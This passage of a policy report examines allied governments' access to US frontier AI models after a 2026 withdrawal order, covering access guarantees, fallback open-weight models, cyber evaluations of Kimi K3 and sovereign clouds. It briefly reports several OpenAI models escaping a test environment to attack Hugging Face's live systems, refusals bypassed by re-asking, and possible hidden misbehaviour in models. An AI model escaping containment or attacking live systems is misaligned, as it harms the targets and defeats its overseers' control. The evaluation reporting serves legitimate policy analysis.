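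The Commerce Department kept the power to reimpose the controls after they ended, so the subject was still sensitive a week later, when NATO leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July. The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO’s Ankara summit* cites an official who expected the closing statement to mention AI and cyber only briefly. Heli Tiirmaa-Klaar, formerly NATO's head of cyber policy, explained that allies avoid formally discussing subjects on which they disagree. The US State Department's cyber bureau did not plan to send anyone, because of a reorganisation. Senator Jeanne Shaheen said she would attend partly to reassure allies that the United States would not "alienate them" over access.

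In its summit declaration, NATO set a goal of acquiring powerful AI models and a secure cloud for military use, according to the Atlantic Council's *Eleven takeaways from the NATO Summit in Ankara*. That shared goal doesn't settle whether one member may later withdraw models from the others.

### Britain's early look at new models

Britain began in a stronger position than the EU. Since it founded the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023, leading developers have voluntarily let the institute test models before release. AISI was also one of the few foreign bodies that could evaluate Mythos early on.

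On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Trump had met Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, on 22 September. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI, and only a set of American organisations could use the model at the time. This was the second time in a month that the company had not submitted a model to AISI, according to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

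A senior US official said the policy applied "because they're American companies". The stated aim, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), was to make American systems secure before partners saw the models. That concern is reasonable, because in one government test Mythos found weaknesses in classified US systems within hours. Any government would want to fix such weaknesses before sharing the model, even with allies.

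Still, early testing may last only a few days, so a short delay could remove most of its value. If the Americans use up the last week before a launch, British testers can only report problems after the model's release. American customers also lose, because AISI helps developers find gaps in their safeguards.

On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the administration had reversed the decision. Rozen (2026), in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models, Telegraph says*, repeated the newspaper's account that developers could again give Britain early access without coming into conflict with the administration. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) interpreted the reversal as a sign of a softer American attitude to international safety work. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, called the reversal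 a big win for Britain and reported that the government would now push for tougher security and international regulation.

Britain had regained permission but still had no right to access. The White House had ended the arrangement with a request to two companies and could do so again. The unpublished US review framework may also limit what developers can share with allies.

G7 digital ministers took up the wider problem in an online meeting on 20 October. In a statement, their chair called for a coordinated approach to sharing information about risks and incidents, according to the Japanese news report *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026). The ministers discussed safety measures for every stage of development, including before release. They also raised the option of a high-level group to connect four existing G7 channels, one each for digital ministries, cybersecurity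 agencies, financial authorities and foreign ministries, but did not decide to create it.

Such a group would at least give an ally someone to call when its access was cut off. But the ministers' plans concern information about models and rely on developers' voluntary cooperation, so they would not entitle anyone to use or test a model. India's prime minister had asked for access in June, but in October India took part only in the discussion of children's safety online.

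### What an access guarantee has to settle

RUSI points out that "trusted partner" is a political label that doesn't specify a level of access. A useful guarantee would have to settle at least seven questions. No government has published an agreement like this, so the terms in the last column of the table are illustrative.

| Question | How a vague promise fails | A term that a court or ally could check |
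|---|---|---|
| Which models? | It covers Mythos 5 but not Mythos 5.1 | Every model the company offers to US customers, with successors and special versions for defenders |
| How soon? | Access comes "as quickly as possible" | Within 14 days of the first US customer |
| Which users? | Washington approves partners one at a time | Named agencies and essential services, including their contractors and foreign staff |
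| How much capacity? | The login works but the queue is hours long | A fixed daily amount of computing, and three times as much in a declared emergency |
| What notice? | The customer learns from the news | 30 days for ordinary changes, and a confidential explanation within 24 hours of an emergency one |
| What exceptions? | "National security" covers anything | A danger in the named model, with the same limits for comparable US users and an automatic end after 14 days |
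| What remedy? | A refund for unused service | A compulsory meeting of ministers within two days, then the loss of a named benefit for the producer |

Governments will find the exceptions hardest to negotiate. A producer state won't promise to keep a dangerous model running, and its allies shouldn't want it to. But they can ask for comparable American users to face the same limits. If a flaw makes a model too dangerous for a German power company to use, it is probably too dangerous for one in Ohio, and officials who have to cut off both will weigh the evidence more carefully.

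RUSI suggests judging government access to models by established security principles, such as proportionality and fixed time limits. Those principles also suit exceptions. Rasser's plan for narrow orders that lapse unless officials justify them would be one way to apply the principles there.

Computing capacity got too little attention at the summits. A developer could honour a promise of "access" during a major cyberattack but give foreign users too little computing time for the model to be useful. Reserving capacity would guard against this, but it costs money even when nobody needs it. A government could lower the cost by letting the developer sell the spare capacity, provided the developer returns it within an hour of a government request.

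### Which promises would have survived June

Governments can write some of these terms into law, buy others in a contract, accept a company's public pledge or negotiate with Washington. None of these would have kept Fable 5 or Mythos 5 available on 12 June unless the US government had already limited its own power to issue the order.

| Type of promise | What it provides | Who can enforce it | Would it have kept the models available in June? |
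|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection right under the EU AI Act | Documents and access for official testing | The European Commission | No; enforcement began on 2 August, and it doesn't cover customers |
| Commercial contract | Service, price and reserved capacity | The customer, in court | No; the supplier had to obey the order |
| Company pledge to fight an order in court | A lawsuit | Mostly the company itself | No; a court would probably have been too slow |
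| Agreement between governments | Whatever they negotiate | The governments, through diplomacy or retaliation | Only with a standing exemption that bound the Commerce Department |

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission demand documents and information from the developer of a general-purpose model. Article 92 lets its AI Office evaluate the model, with help from independent experts, and demand access for that purpose, including to source code. A developer that refuses can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

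These powers are strongest against a company that wants to keep selling in Europe, and much weaker once the producer state has forbidden those sales. If the Commission had demanded access to Mythos 5 while an order like June's was in force, Anthropic would have had to risk a European fine or break American export law. As an American company, it would almost certainly have obeyed its own government. A request for existing test reports might have had a better chance, because the order covered the models but not everything written about them.

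Inspecting a model also serves a different purpose from using it. If the AI Office can test Mythos for a week, it learns what attackers might do with the model, but a Belgian water company still can't use it to scan its own software. CEPS (2026) wants the AI Office to be able to evaluate hacking ability with its own staff, and complains that ENISA spent weeks "petitioning a private American lab". This would make European judgements more independent, but the staff would still need a model to test, and for closed models that depends on the developer.

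A commercial contract is the best way to get reserved capacity, a stable price and notice before a model is retired. It can also require the supplier to help move the customer's work elsewhere. But contracts usually excuse a supplier that stops service because the law requires it to. Even without that exception, the customer would get compensation only months later, when the emergency was over.

Microsoft has gone further than most suppliers. In its European Digital Commitments, published after Trump announced sweeping tariffs in 2025, it promised to sue if any government ordered it to suspend or cease cloud operations in Europe. The June order removed two of another company's models from Microsoft's cloud but left the cloud running, so the pledge as worded probably didn't apply. A broader pledge would have helped only if a court had acted within days. Still, a pledge to sue makes an order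 politically riskier, and it gives foreign customers, who may struggle to sue in an American court themselves, a well-funded company to do it for them.

Only the US government could have changed the order's reach in advance. It has made standing exceptions before, as in 2024, when it dropped licence requirements for much of its defence trade with Australia and Britain, its partners in the AUKUS defence pact. A similar exemption for allied agencies that use frontier models could have kept Mythos 5 running in London while other users waited for access. A treaty or an act of Congress would give stronger protection than a Commerce Department rule, which the department can change itself.

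### Why a promise can fail in a crisis

American promises of access to AI face what economists and political scientists call a commitment problem, in which a state gains from making a promise today but will gain from breaking it later, and everyone can see this in advance. The United States benefits when allies build their banks and armies around American models, but once they have done so, it may gain more in a crisis by keeping the best model or the computing time for itself.

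A self-interested producer keeps its promise only if it would lose more by breaking it than it would gain by withholding access. The main losses are trade during the cut-off, business from customers who leave for good, and damage from retaliation. The producer will give less weight to retaliation if it doubts that its ally would carry it out.

This example and its figures are invented. A country called Arden buys AI services that earn the producer country's companies $1 billion in profit a year. During a war scare, the producer country considers cutting Arden off for three months to free computing time for its own agencies and prevent Arden's rivals from stealing the model. The producer country's officials value the cutoff at $4 billion.

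The companies would lose $0.25 billion in profit during the three months. A quarter of Arden's customers would then leave for good, which would cost another $0.25 billion a year, or $1.25 billion over five years. The total loss would be $1.5 billion, so the producer would break its promise.

Now suppose Arden makes a part that the producer's chip industry needs, and withholding it would do $3 billion of damage. This would also hurt Arden's own factory, so the producer sees only a 50% chance that Arden would carry out the threat. Retaliation therefore adds $1.5 billion to the expected cost. If Arden's neighbours agree in advance to share its losses, the producer might raise its estimate to 90%.

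| Billions of dollars | No retaliation | Arden threatens alone | Arden's neighbours share its losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit lost during the cut-off | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Profit lost from customers who leave | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Expected damage from retaliation | 0 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Total cost of breaking the promise | 1.5 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| Gain from withholding | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Does the producer keep its promise? | No | No | Yes, narrowly |

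In this example, the neighbours changed the result only by making Arden's threat more believable, without building a model or a chip. But officials may care less about lost profits than the companies do, because the companies bear most of the loss. If officials count only half of that loss, the total in the last column falls from $4.2 billion to $3.45 billion and the promise fails again. In a real war, the gain from withholding might be $10 billion, and then none of these threats would be enough.

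A guarantee is therefore most reliable in disputes that matter little to the producer, such as a quarrel over tariffs or a false alarm about a jailbreak. It is still worth having, because the June case may have been a dispute of this kind. An ally that fears a major war should rely on it less.

Macron warned about customers leaving for good. His warning carries more weight if they have a good alternative, and Chinese developers increasingly provide one. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) points out that Chinese models can win customers by being useful and available, even if they don't beat American ones. But Washington would lose less from a future order that spared American users than it did from June's.

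### What an ally can bring to the bargain

Allies can make a cut-off more damaging to the United States by withholding several things it needs, though most of these measures work slowly. The best-known example is chipmaking equipment. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips, which TSMC makes for the American designers. If the Dutch government stopped exports, installed machines would keep working until they needed parts or repairs, so the pressure would build over months. It would hurt TSMC first, even though TSMC had not caused the dispute. ASML also depends on American components, which Washington could withhold in response.

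Access to a large market is easier to use as leverage in small steps. European governments could favour suppliers that accept strong guarantees when they award contracts, and they would lose little by threatening to do so. Legal retaliation through the EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since 2023, is harder. The instrument lets the EU restrict trade with a country that tries to coerce it, but the procedure can take months and requires broad agreement among the member states. It might not apply at all to an order like June's, which demanded nothing from Europe.

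Data gives its supplier lasting influence over a developer only if it stays valuable and the supplier keeps providing more. Once a hospital system has handed over its old records, the developer has a copy and the hospital system has little leverage left, but a national cyber agency that supplies new attack reports every day still has something to bargain with.

Britain's strongest asset is its skill at testing. Bloomberg, as cited by Stan, describes AISI as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. According to RUSI, developers will need outside evaluators with deeper access to find jailbreaks as models become more sophisticated. A country that regularly finds dangerous flaws before release is harder to exclude. This may have helped Britain in October, but its position as a close intelligence ally could explain the reversal equally well.

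Countries with spare electricity can offer sites for data centres. Before construction starts, the host can set conditions, such as reserving part of the computing for local hospitals in an emergency. It has less leverage afterwards, because cutting the power would harm its own users and deter future investors. The UAE used hosting and investment to bargain for American chips, and it still wants a say in the rules. Omran Sharaf, its assistant foreign minister for advanced technology, told Axios that partners should take part in controlling such technologies, "rather than having something that gets imposed".

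All of these assets give governments the most leverage before they sign an agreement. European governments could have made signing Pax Silica conditional on a written exemption for their security agencies. They may have had good reasons not to, since they also need secure supplies of chips and minerals, but they could ask for one in the next agreement. Around the start of July, the EU sent a delegation to Washington to plan a technology dialogue that would cover frontier models, chip supply and cybersecurity together. Combining these subjects makes sense because Europe has more to offer on chips than on models.

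### What the bargain costs

Washington's first demand will probably be that allies distance themselves from China. One of the diplomats who favoured the trusted-partner scheme in June presented it as a way to stop China from catching up. An ally could accept a ban on passing American models to Chinese companies without losing much. A ban on running Chinese models would hurt it far more, because it would lose its best open-weight fallback and rely even more on the guarantee it had accepted the ban to get.

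Independent testing could also suffer. If AISI needs Washington's goodwill to see each new model, it may hesitate to publish an embarrassing finding the week before a launch. There is no evidence that this has happened, but an agreement could reduce the temptation by settling in advance how long testing lasts and AISI's right to publish. Regnier told Axios in July that the EU's "sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation", which presumably includes the AI Office's inspection powers. However, RUSI notes that developers are more reluctant to give access to a body that also regulates them.

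Special deals also divide allies. In early June, some European organisations were about to get Mythos while ENISA was still discussing terms. Later that month, Rose and colleagues reported that no European bank had it. A government with privileged access has a reason to stay quiet when its neighbour loses service. In Arden's case, this could lower the chance of retaliation from 90% back to 50%, and the promise would fail.

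Allies could insist on a most-favoured-nation clause for frontier models, at least for hospitals, power grids and security agencies. Under this clause, long used in trade treaties, a country that gives one partner better terms must give the others the same. That would make it harder for Washington to reward one ally at another's expense, but Washington might also offer less to everyone. Britain, which has the most to lose from equal treatment, would have to decide whether a shared right is worth more than its own head start.

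## How to keep running when a foreign model is withdrawn

An access guarantee is least reliable in the most serious disputes, so a government also needs a way to manage without the model. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that organisations use two independent suppliers, preferably in different producer states, and keep an open-weight model as a fallback, ideally in a domestic data centre. A withdrawal like June's would then limit their work but not stop it. In a June 2026 memorandum, the US president similarly told national-security agencies to adapt commercial or open-source models from diverse suppliers and to keep control of the systems that run their missions.

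### Building a fallback

Officials start by listing every service that depends on a model. Some software calls a model in the background, so they have to search invoices, network logs and contractors' products in addition to asking managers. They then rank the services by how much harm an hour without the model would do. The table shows this ranking for Arden, the invented country from the bargaining example, using invented figures.

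| Service in Arden | Harm per hour without a model | How long staff can cope | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating emergency calls | $150,000, and possibly lives | Minutes | An open-weight model that is always running |
| Sorting security alerts for the power grid | $50,000, more during an attack | Hours | An open-weight model that starts within an hour |
| Checking benefit claims | $8,000 | A week | A second supplier, then the open-weight model |
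| Drafting reports | $300 | Months | None |

Next, engineers test each service on the second supplier's model and on an open-weight one. They can replay several hundred past requests and compare the answers with those that staff approved. If the usual model misjudges 2% of security alerts and the open-weight model misjudges 5%, switching to the open-weight model would add 300 mistakes a day when there are 10,000 alerts a day. The grid operator has to decide in advance whether its staff could catch them.

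Storing the weights is the cheap part, because Kimi K3's 2.8 terabytes fit on one ordinary hard disk. The government should also store the software that runs the model, a digital fingerprint that reveals tampering, and the licence. K3's custom licence lets other organisations run the model on their own machines, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Woodward and Rogoyski advise against relying on a company that hosts the open-weight model, because a government can close that service as easily as the original one.

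The hardware costs much more. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for K3. If each chip and the equipment around it cost $40,000, one running copy would cost about $2.6 million, before electricity and staff. One copy may be too slow for a whole government, in which case the ranking determines which services use it first.

Finally, the government has to rehearse switching to its fallback model. It can turn off the main model for one low-risk service for an hour, then for a day, and later do the same for important services while staff stand by. Staff should record how long each switch took and what broke. Engineers need to repeat the rehearsal when either model changes, because the change may break a fallback that used to work.

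A tested fallback may also make a cut-off less likely. In *Access, not ownership, key to AI sovereignty outside US* (Ito, 2026), a co-founder of the Japanese AI company Sakana AI argues that restricting one model has much less strategic value if users can easily switch to others. A fallback should help deter a government that wants concessions, but would do little to deter one that fears the theft of a model or wants the computing time for itself.

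### Why an agent is hard to move

If a program only sends text to a model and displays the answer, switching models may take little more than a new address and password. An agent is harder to move because it works through a task in many steps and uses tools such as databases, email and code editors.

An agent's instructions may rely on one model's habits. Told to "close resolved cases", one model might ask a person about doubtful ones, while its replacement might close them. Moonshot warns that its K3 model may make unexpected decisions for the user when instructions are ambiguous, and advises developers to set explicit limits. Models also differ in how they send requests to tools, so a new one might put a date in the wrong field or call the wrong database.

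An agent that can read personal files and send email needs approval from the organisation's security staff, who may have tested it with only one model. They should approve the fallback model before a crisis and give it fewer permissions at first. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend narrow login rights, separate network sections and enough logging for staff to notice when an agent has gone beyond its task.

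Small differences in reliability also grow over a long task. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 20-step task without error 82% of the time. At 97% per step, the figure is 54%. This assumes that mistakes are independent and that the agent never corrects them, so real agents may do better. But a test of single answers could easily miss the difference between 99% and 97%, so engineers have to test the whole task.

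### Two American suppliers

A second American supplier protects well against trouble at one company. If each of two suppliers has a 5% chance of failing in a given year, and the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. Adding a 2% chance that Washington bars foreigners from all American frontier models raises that to about 2.2%. Nearly all of this risk comes from the possible ban, so a third or fourth American supplier would hardly reduce it.

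In June, customers could still switch to OpenAI, but OpenAI answers to the same officials as Anthropic. Its president, Greg Brockman, said the company had to work "very closely with the government" before releasing GPT-5.6 (Forlini, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, 2026).

A supplier in China would be independent of those officials, but it would expose the customer's data and service to the Chinese government instead. Running an open-weight model in the customer's own country avoids both problems, provided the model is good enough.

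### What Kimi K3 could do

The British and American government testing centres, UK AISI and CAISI, examined that question for cybersecurity in July 2026, a week after Moonshot announced K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two main tests. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser, and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. The last stage is "arbitrary code execution", which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The second test is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. Starting with a foothold in the network, the model has to complete a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

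| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model in June | Leading American closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | About 76% |
| Flaws that led to arbitrary code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average progress through the 32 steps | Step 17 | Step 11 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in 10 attempts | 1 | Not reported | 6 and 7 for the best two |

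The 76% average comes from ThreatCluster's *Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*, which summarises a newspaper report on the evaluation.

The testers switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards to measure the models' maximum capability. Ordinary customers get those models with the safeguards on, so for some security work they might get more help from K3, whose own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The table fairly represents what trusted partners with an unfiltered model would lose if it were withdrawn. The simulated network was also easier to attack than a real one because it had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route its designers had deliberately left open.

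By late 2026, newer open-weight models offered a better fallback, but they still lagged about twice as far behind in cybersecurity as in general work. Amazon's Ergo also gave an American alternative to governments that can't use Chinese models.

### When an older model is enough

Much of the work that organisations give to AI doesn't need the newest model. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) lists routine coding, summaries, data extraction and customer service as examples. One investor told Axios that open models would eventually handle 95% of companies' requests. Developers were already using them heavily in July, when Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI services.

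Woodward and Rogoyski also put some security work on this list, including sorting logs, writing rules that detect attacks, deciding which software to patch first and reviewing code. A case from July supports them. Several OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Hugging Face fended off the attack with considerable effort and the help of open-weight models.

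A lagging model is a poor substitute when the result depends on which model an opponent has. If attackers search a hospital's software with a newer model, they may find flaws that the hospital's older one misses. A lagging model may also fail to prove that a newly found flaw is dangerous, since that can require the kind of working attack that K3 never completed on ExploitBench. Long agent tasks are a weakness even without an opponent, because errors accumulate.

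A cheaper model can make up some of the difference through repeated attempts. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of one full run on a simulated network, at advertised prices, at about $85 for each of two Claude models, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. A defender could run DeepSeek's model about 70 times for the price of one Claude run. More attempts would help with flaws that the model finds occasionally but not with those beyond its ability.

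### What a fallback costs and saves

Woodward and Rogoyski give rough costs for four kinds of control that a country without frontier developers can realistically afford.

| Form of sovereignty | What the country gets | Indicative cost | Risk it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | Domestic machines that run open-weight or licensed models for government and essential services | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Withdrawal of a foreign model |
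| Data and governance | Control of training and operational data, and legal power to audit AI systems | Modest, mainly legal and institutional | Foreign access to sensitive data |
| National models | Open-weight models adapted to local languages and needs | Single-digit millions of dollars per model | Neglect by the market |
| Evaluation and talent | Independent tests and people who can run and adapt models | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Inability to judge or use AI |

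Of the items in the table, only inference keeps services running, but it needs the people listed in the last row to run it. Whether it is worth the money depends mostly on how long a cut-off lasts.

Arden's four services together lose about $5 million a day without a model. Suppose officials expect a 10% chance each year of a cut-off that lasts 18 days, as long as the June controls did, and the fallback prevents 70% of the loss. The expected saving is:

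0.10 × 18 days × $5 million × 0.70 = $6.3 million a year

With a 180-day cut-off, the saving is $63 million. If the fallback costs $30 million a year, Arden would lose money on it in the first case and gain in the second. The fallback would break even with a cut-off of about 86 days.

This calculation assumes the fallback starts immediately. If switching takes three days, the expected saving in the 18-day case falls by a sixth, to $5.25 million. If it takes three weeks, the fallback saves nothing. In the 180-day case, a three-day delay hardly matters, but the stored model has time to fall behind, and 70% may be too optimistic by the end.

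A government may also care more about the worst case than the average. In nine years out of ten the fallback prevents no cut-off losses, and in the tenth it prevents $63 million or $630 million. A country might reasonably pay extra to avoid the worst case, as people do when they insure a house. The daily loss could also be much higher than $5 million if the cut-off came during a war or a cyberattack, and no dollar figure fully accounts for deaths after a failed emergency call.

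Other omissions understate the fallback's value. It also protects against a supplier's bankruptcy or a shortage of computing, and its machines can do useful work in normal times. The 10% yearly chance is the weakest number, because a single order in June is too little evidence for a reliable estimate. Officials should check whether their decision would change at 2% or 20%. At 2%, even the 180-day case saves only $12.6 million a year.

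### Whether the fallback can also fail

The sum also depends on Arden being able to keep a good open-weight model. Nobody can switch off a stored copy from abroad, but the copy has its own risks, and new versions may stop coming.

Anyone with the weights can remove a model's safeguards, often easily. AISI's testers got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals just by asking again. A ministry that runs such a model therefore has to add its own filters and logs. Criminals can download the model too, whether or not the ministry uses it.

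There are also doubts about how some models were built. A White House official said that Moonshot built K3 with banned Nvidia chips and by distilling American models, but Nvidia's chief executive disagreed (Stan, 2026, *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*). If the US government acted on such claims, a foreign company that ran K3 might worry about its American business. A developer may also have trained a model to behave badly in rare circumstances. Tests can't rule this out, so a government should keep the model away from the open internet and limit what it can change.

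American officials have considered discouraging the use of Chinese models through limits on government purchases, security warnings and the Commerce Department's Entity List, according to an Axios report relayed by ChinaTechNews in *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). Listing a company would effectively block American access to its technology without a licence. In June, a government panel approved listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, as Stan (2026) reports in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that sanctions and listings would be "on the table" for large-scale covert distillation, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026).

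By mid-October, the US government had listed none of the Chinese open-weight developers over distillation. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes an approach narrower than a full ban, made up of purchasing bans, technical defences against distillation and support for American open models. *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* (Uko, 2026) notes that a full ban would be very hard to enforce because people can download the models. But it would be much easier to enforce against a large bank or ministry than against an individual, and the organisations that most need a fallback are the most likely to obey.

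The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) points out that if Washington asked allies to adopt the same limits, one government would control both the allies' main supply and their fallback. A government can prepare by making sure any access agreement lets it keep and run weights it obtained lawfully.

China could also hold back new models under its draft export controls, and companies may stop publishing weights for their own reasons. Governments have relied on very few model families. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* counts 36 uses of existing open models across 23 government-backed projects. Meta's Llama accounts for 14, France's Mistral for 7, Google's Gemma for 6 and Alibaba's Qwen for 5. Meta has since said that its Muse Spark model is unsuitable for open release in its current form, and Alibaba has signalled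 a more closed approach. If a country tests models from at least two families, one company's decision to stop publishing weights would not end its supply of updates.

### The July dispute over open weights

K3's release led to an argument in Washington about whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models. In a letter on 22 July, the Little Tech Association, writing for 179 founders and companies, asked the government to base safeguards on what a model can do, who uses it and how. The association accepted stricter rules for services that a Chinese company operates. It saw no need for them when Chinese weights run on American machines, unless the foreign company kept some control or could see the data. Woodward and Rogoyski highlight this distinction. A foreign government that runs K3 on its own machines relies on it too.

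Two days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared a second letter, which Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) reproduces with a longer list of signatories. The letter argues that defenders need models comparable to attackers' models, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. It acknowledges that developers can't recall published weights but argues against banning open weights. It also defends distillation as a normal technique, while supporting narrower action against unlawful copying.

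OpenAI is on the longer list, although on the day of the first letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that it and Anthropic were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. OpenAI's spokesperson said that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness" but showed the need for a national system to test new models. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign.

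Dario Amodei replied in a post on Anthropic's website on 27 July that the company had never sought a ban, and that barring American businesses from open models would not stop criminals or foreign armies. He wants the government to keep advanced chips out of China, stop large-scale distillation and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models. But he disputed the claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he argued, a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while vaccines and other defences would take years.

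The best examples on each side of the open-weights debate concern different dangers. Hugging Face's defence shows that open models can help against a cyberattack, where a defender can respond within hours, but it is little evidence about a biological virus. Testing each model for each danger, as Amodei proposes, would resolve more of the disagreement than a general rule for or against open weights.

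Both sides also have money at stake. Forlini points out that Nvidia sells the chips that run open models and that companies such as Replit, which build products on other developers' models, want cheaper models. Closed-model developers could gain customers if rules held back their free competitors, which is why David Sacks warned of regulatory capture here too.

The measures that Amodei supports could affect foreign governments even without a ban. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to computing overseas, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). With a one-year gap, a government that stored each new release would hold a model that was six months old on average instead of three, in addition to however far the model trailed the leading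 ones when it was released. Successful limits on Chinese AI would therefore also weaken the fallback for America's allies.

### What a "sovereign" cloud protects

Many governments would rather buy a fallback than build one, and American companies now market several products as sovereign. Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026) find in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* that these products increase local control of data and machines but often change the form of a country's dependence without removing it. Whether such a product would keep working after a cut-off depends on who holds the model's weights, who supplies updates and who controls the encryption keys. The last column of the table shows how an order like June's would affect each arrangement.

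| Offer | Who runs it and controls the keys | Where weights and updates come from | After an order to withdraw a closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| American cloud with extra controls | The American company runs it; the customer can hold the keys | The American company or the model's developer | The model stops |
| Cloud run by a local partner | The partner runs it and manages access | American technology; the contract determines who holds the weights | The model probably stops if the American side can still withdraw it |
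| Disconnected cloud | Approved local staff | A local copy, with updates from the supplier | An installed model can keep running, without updates |
| OpenAI's models in a local data centre | Depends on the agreement | OpenAI keeps its models proprietary | The model probably stops |
| Nvidia "AI factory" with open-weight models | Often a national telecom company | A local copy; Nvidia supplies new chips and software | An open-weight model keeps running |

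A customer that holds its own encryption keys can make its data unreadable to Microsoft, but holding the keys doesn't ensure that Microsoft will keep the service running. A data centre in the customer's country doesn't ensure this either if the model's owner can still withdraw the model.

Local ownership helps more with foreign demands for data. The French defence company Thales owns most of S3NS, which runs a cloud built on Google's technology. Amazon's European cloud has separate machines and staff who live in the EU, but Amazon owns it through German subsidiaries, so Meinhardt and colleagues consider its legal protection narrower. They also read Amazon's and Microsoft's promises to contest orders to suspend service in Europe as an implicit admission that American law still applies to their clouds, since the promises would otherwise be unnecessary.

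Disconnected clouds come closest to a true fallback. They run apart from the supplier's worldwide network, and some have no internet connection. But Meinhardt and colleagues report doubts about how isolated some of them are and whether they end European defence agencies' dependence on American suppliers. For example, the software may stop working when a licence expires, or need a login that the supplier checks remotely.

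Nvidia offers governments more ownership, including open-weight models that they can adapt. It says suppliers can deliver some AI factories in as little as 90 days, which is quick for a data centre but too slow to help a government that orders one after an 18-day cut-off has begun. The government also comes to depend on Nvidia's software, and switching to another chipmaker can mean rewriting a lot of code.

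A buyer can test these claims before paying in full. The contract could require the supplier to disconnect the system for 30 days while local staff run it, restart it and replace a failed machine with parts already in the country. The test should include the services the government ranks highest, because a cloud could keep documents available and still be unable to run the emergency translator.

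## Building national or shared frontier models

A fallback system runs a model that someone else trained, so it stays current only while developers keep publishing new weights. A state that trains its own models can replace them when they become outdated, and can choose their training data and what they refuse to do.

It would still depend on American-designed chips. After a cut-off, it could keep running those it had but might be unable to buy more.

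### What governments are building

The CNAS index is the broadest count of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. Under the rules in CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026), a project has to pass three tests:

- The government has documented its role, for example in a law, contract or grant agreement, and contributes something of value, such as money, land or chip time.
- The project explicitly aims to strengthen national security, the economy, or the country's language and culture.
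- It creates real AI capacity. If the budget is public, the government's share must be at least $2 million for infrastructure or $250,000 for a model or dataset.

CNAS counts data centres only if they are in the country or its region. It leaves out most research grants and contracts that only buy access to a commercial model. It sets low financial thresholds to include poorer countries. The number of projects is a poor guide to capacity, because a small language model and a huge data centre each count once.

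CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts 184 projects in 67 countries by mid-2026, up from one in January 2023. India has the most, with 11, and 40% of the countries have only one. Of the projects added in the first half of 2026, 80% were for infrastructure such as data centres.

More than three-fifths of the infrastructure and model projects have a disclosed foreign partner. Four-fifths of those involve an American company, so American firms take part in at least half of all the projects. According to CNAS, Nvidia alone supplies chips for 45% of infrastructure projects. The share with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% to 37% after April, but some of these projects may have undisclosed foreign suppliers.

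Most model projects that disclose their starting point adapt a foreign open-weight model. By June 2026, 21 projects were training models from scratch, more than twice as many as at the end of 2024. CNAS puts the share training from scratch at about 40%, although 21 of the roughly 63 projects it lists would be a third. All of these models are far behind the frontier, and about two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion weights, a fortieth of Kimi K3's total.

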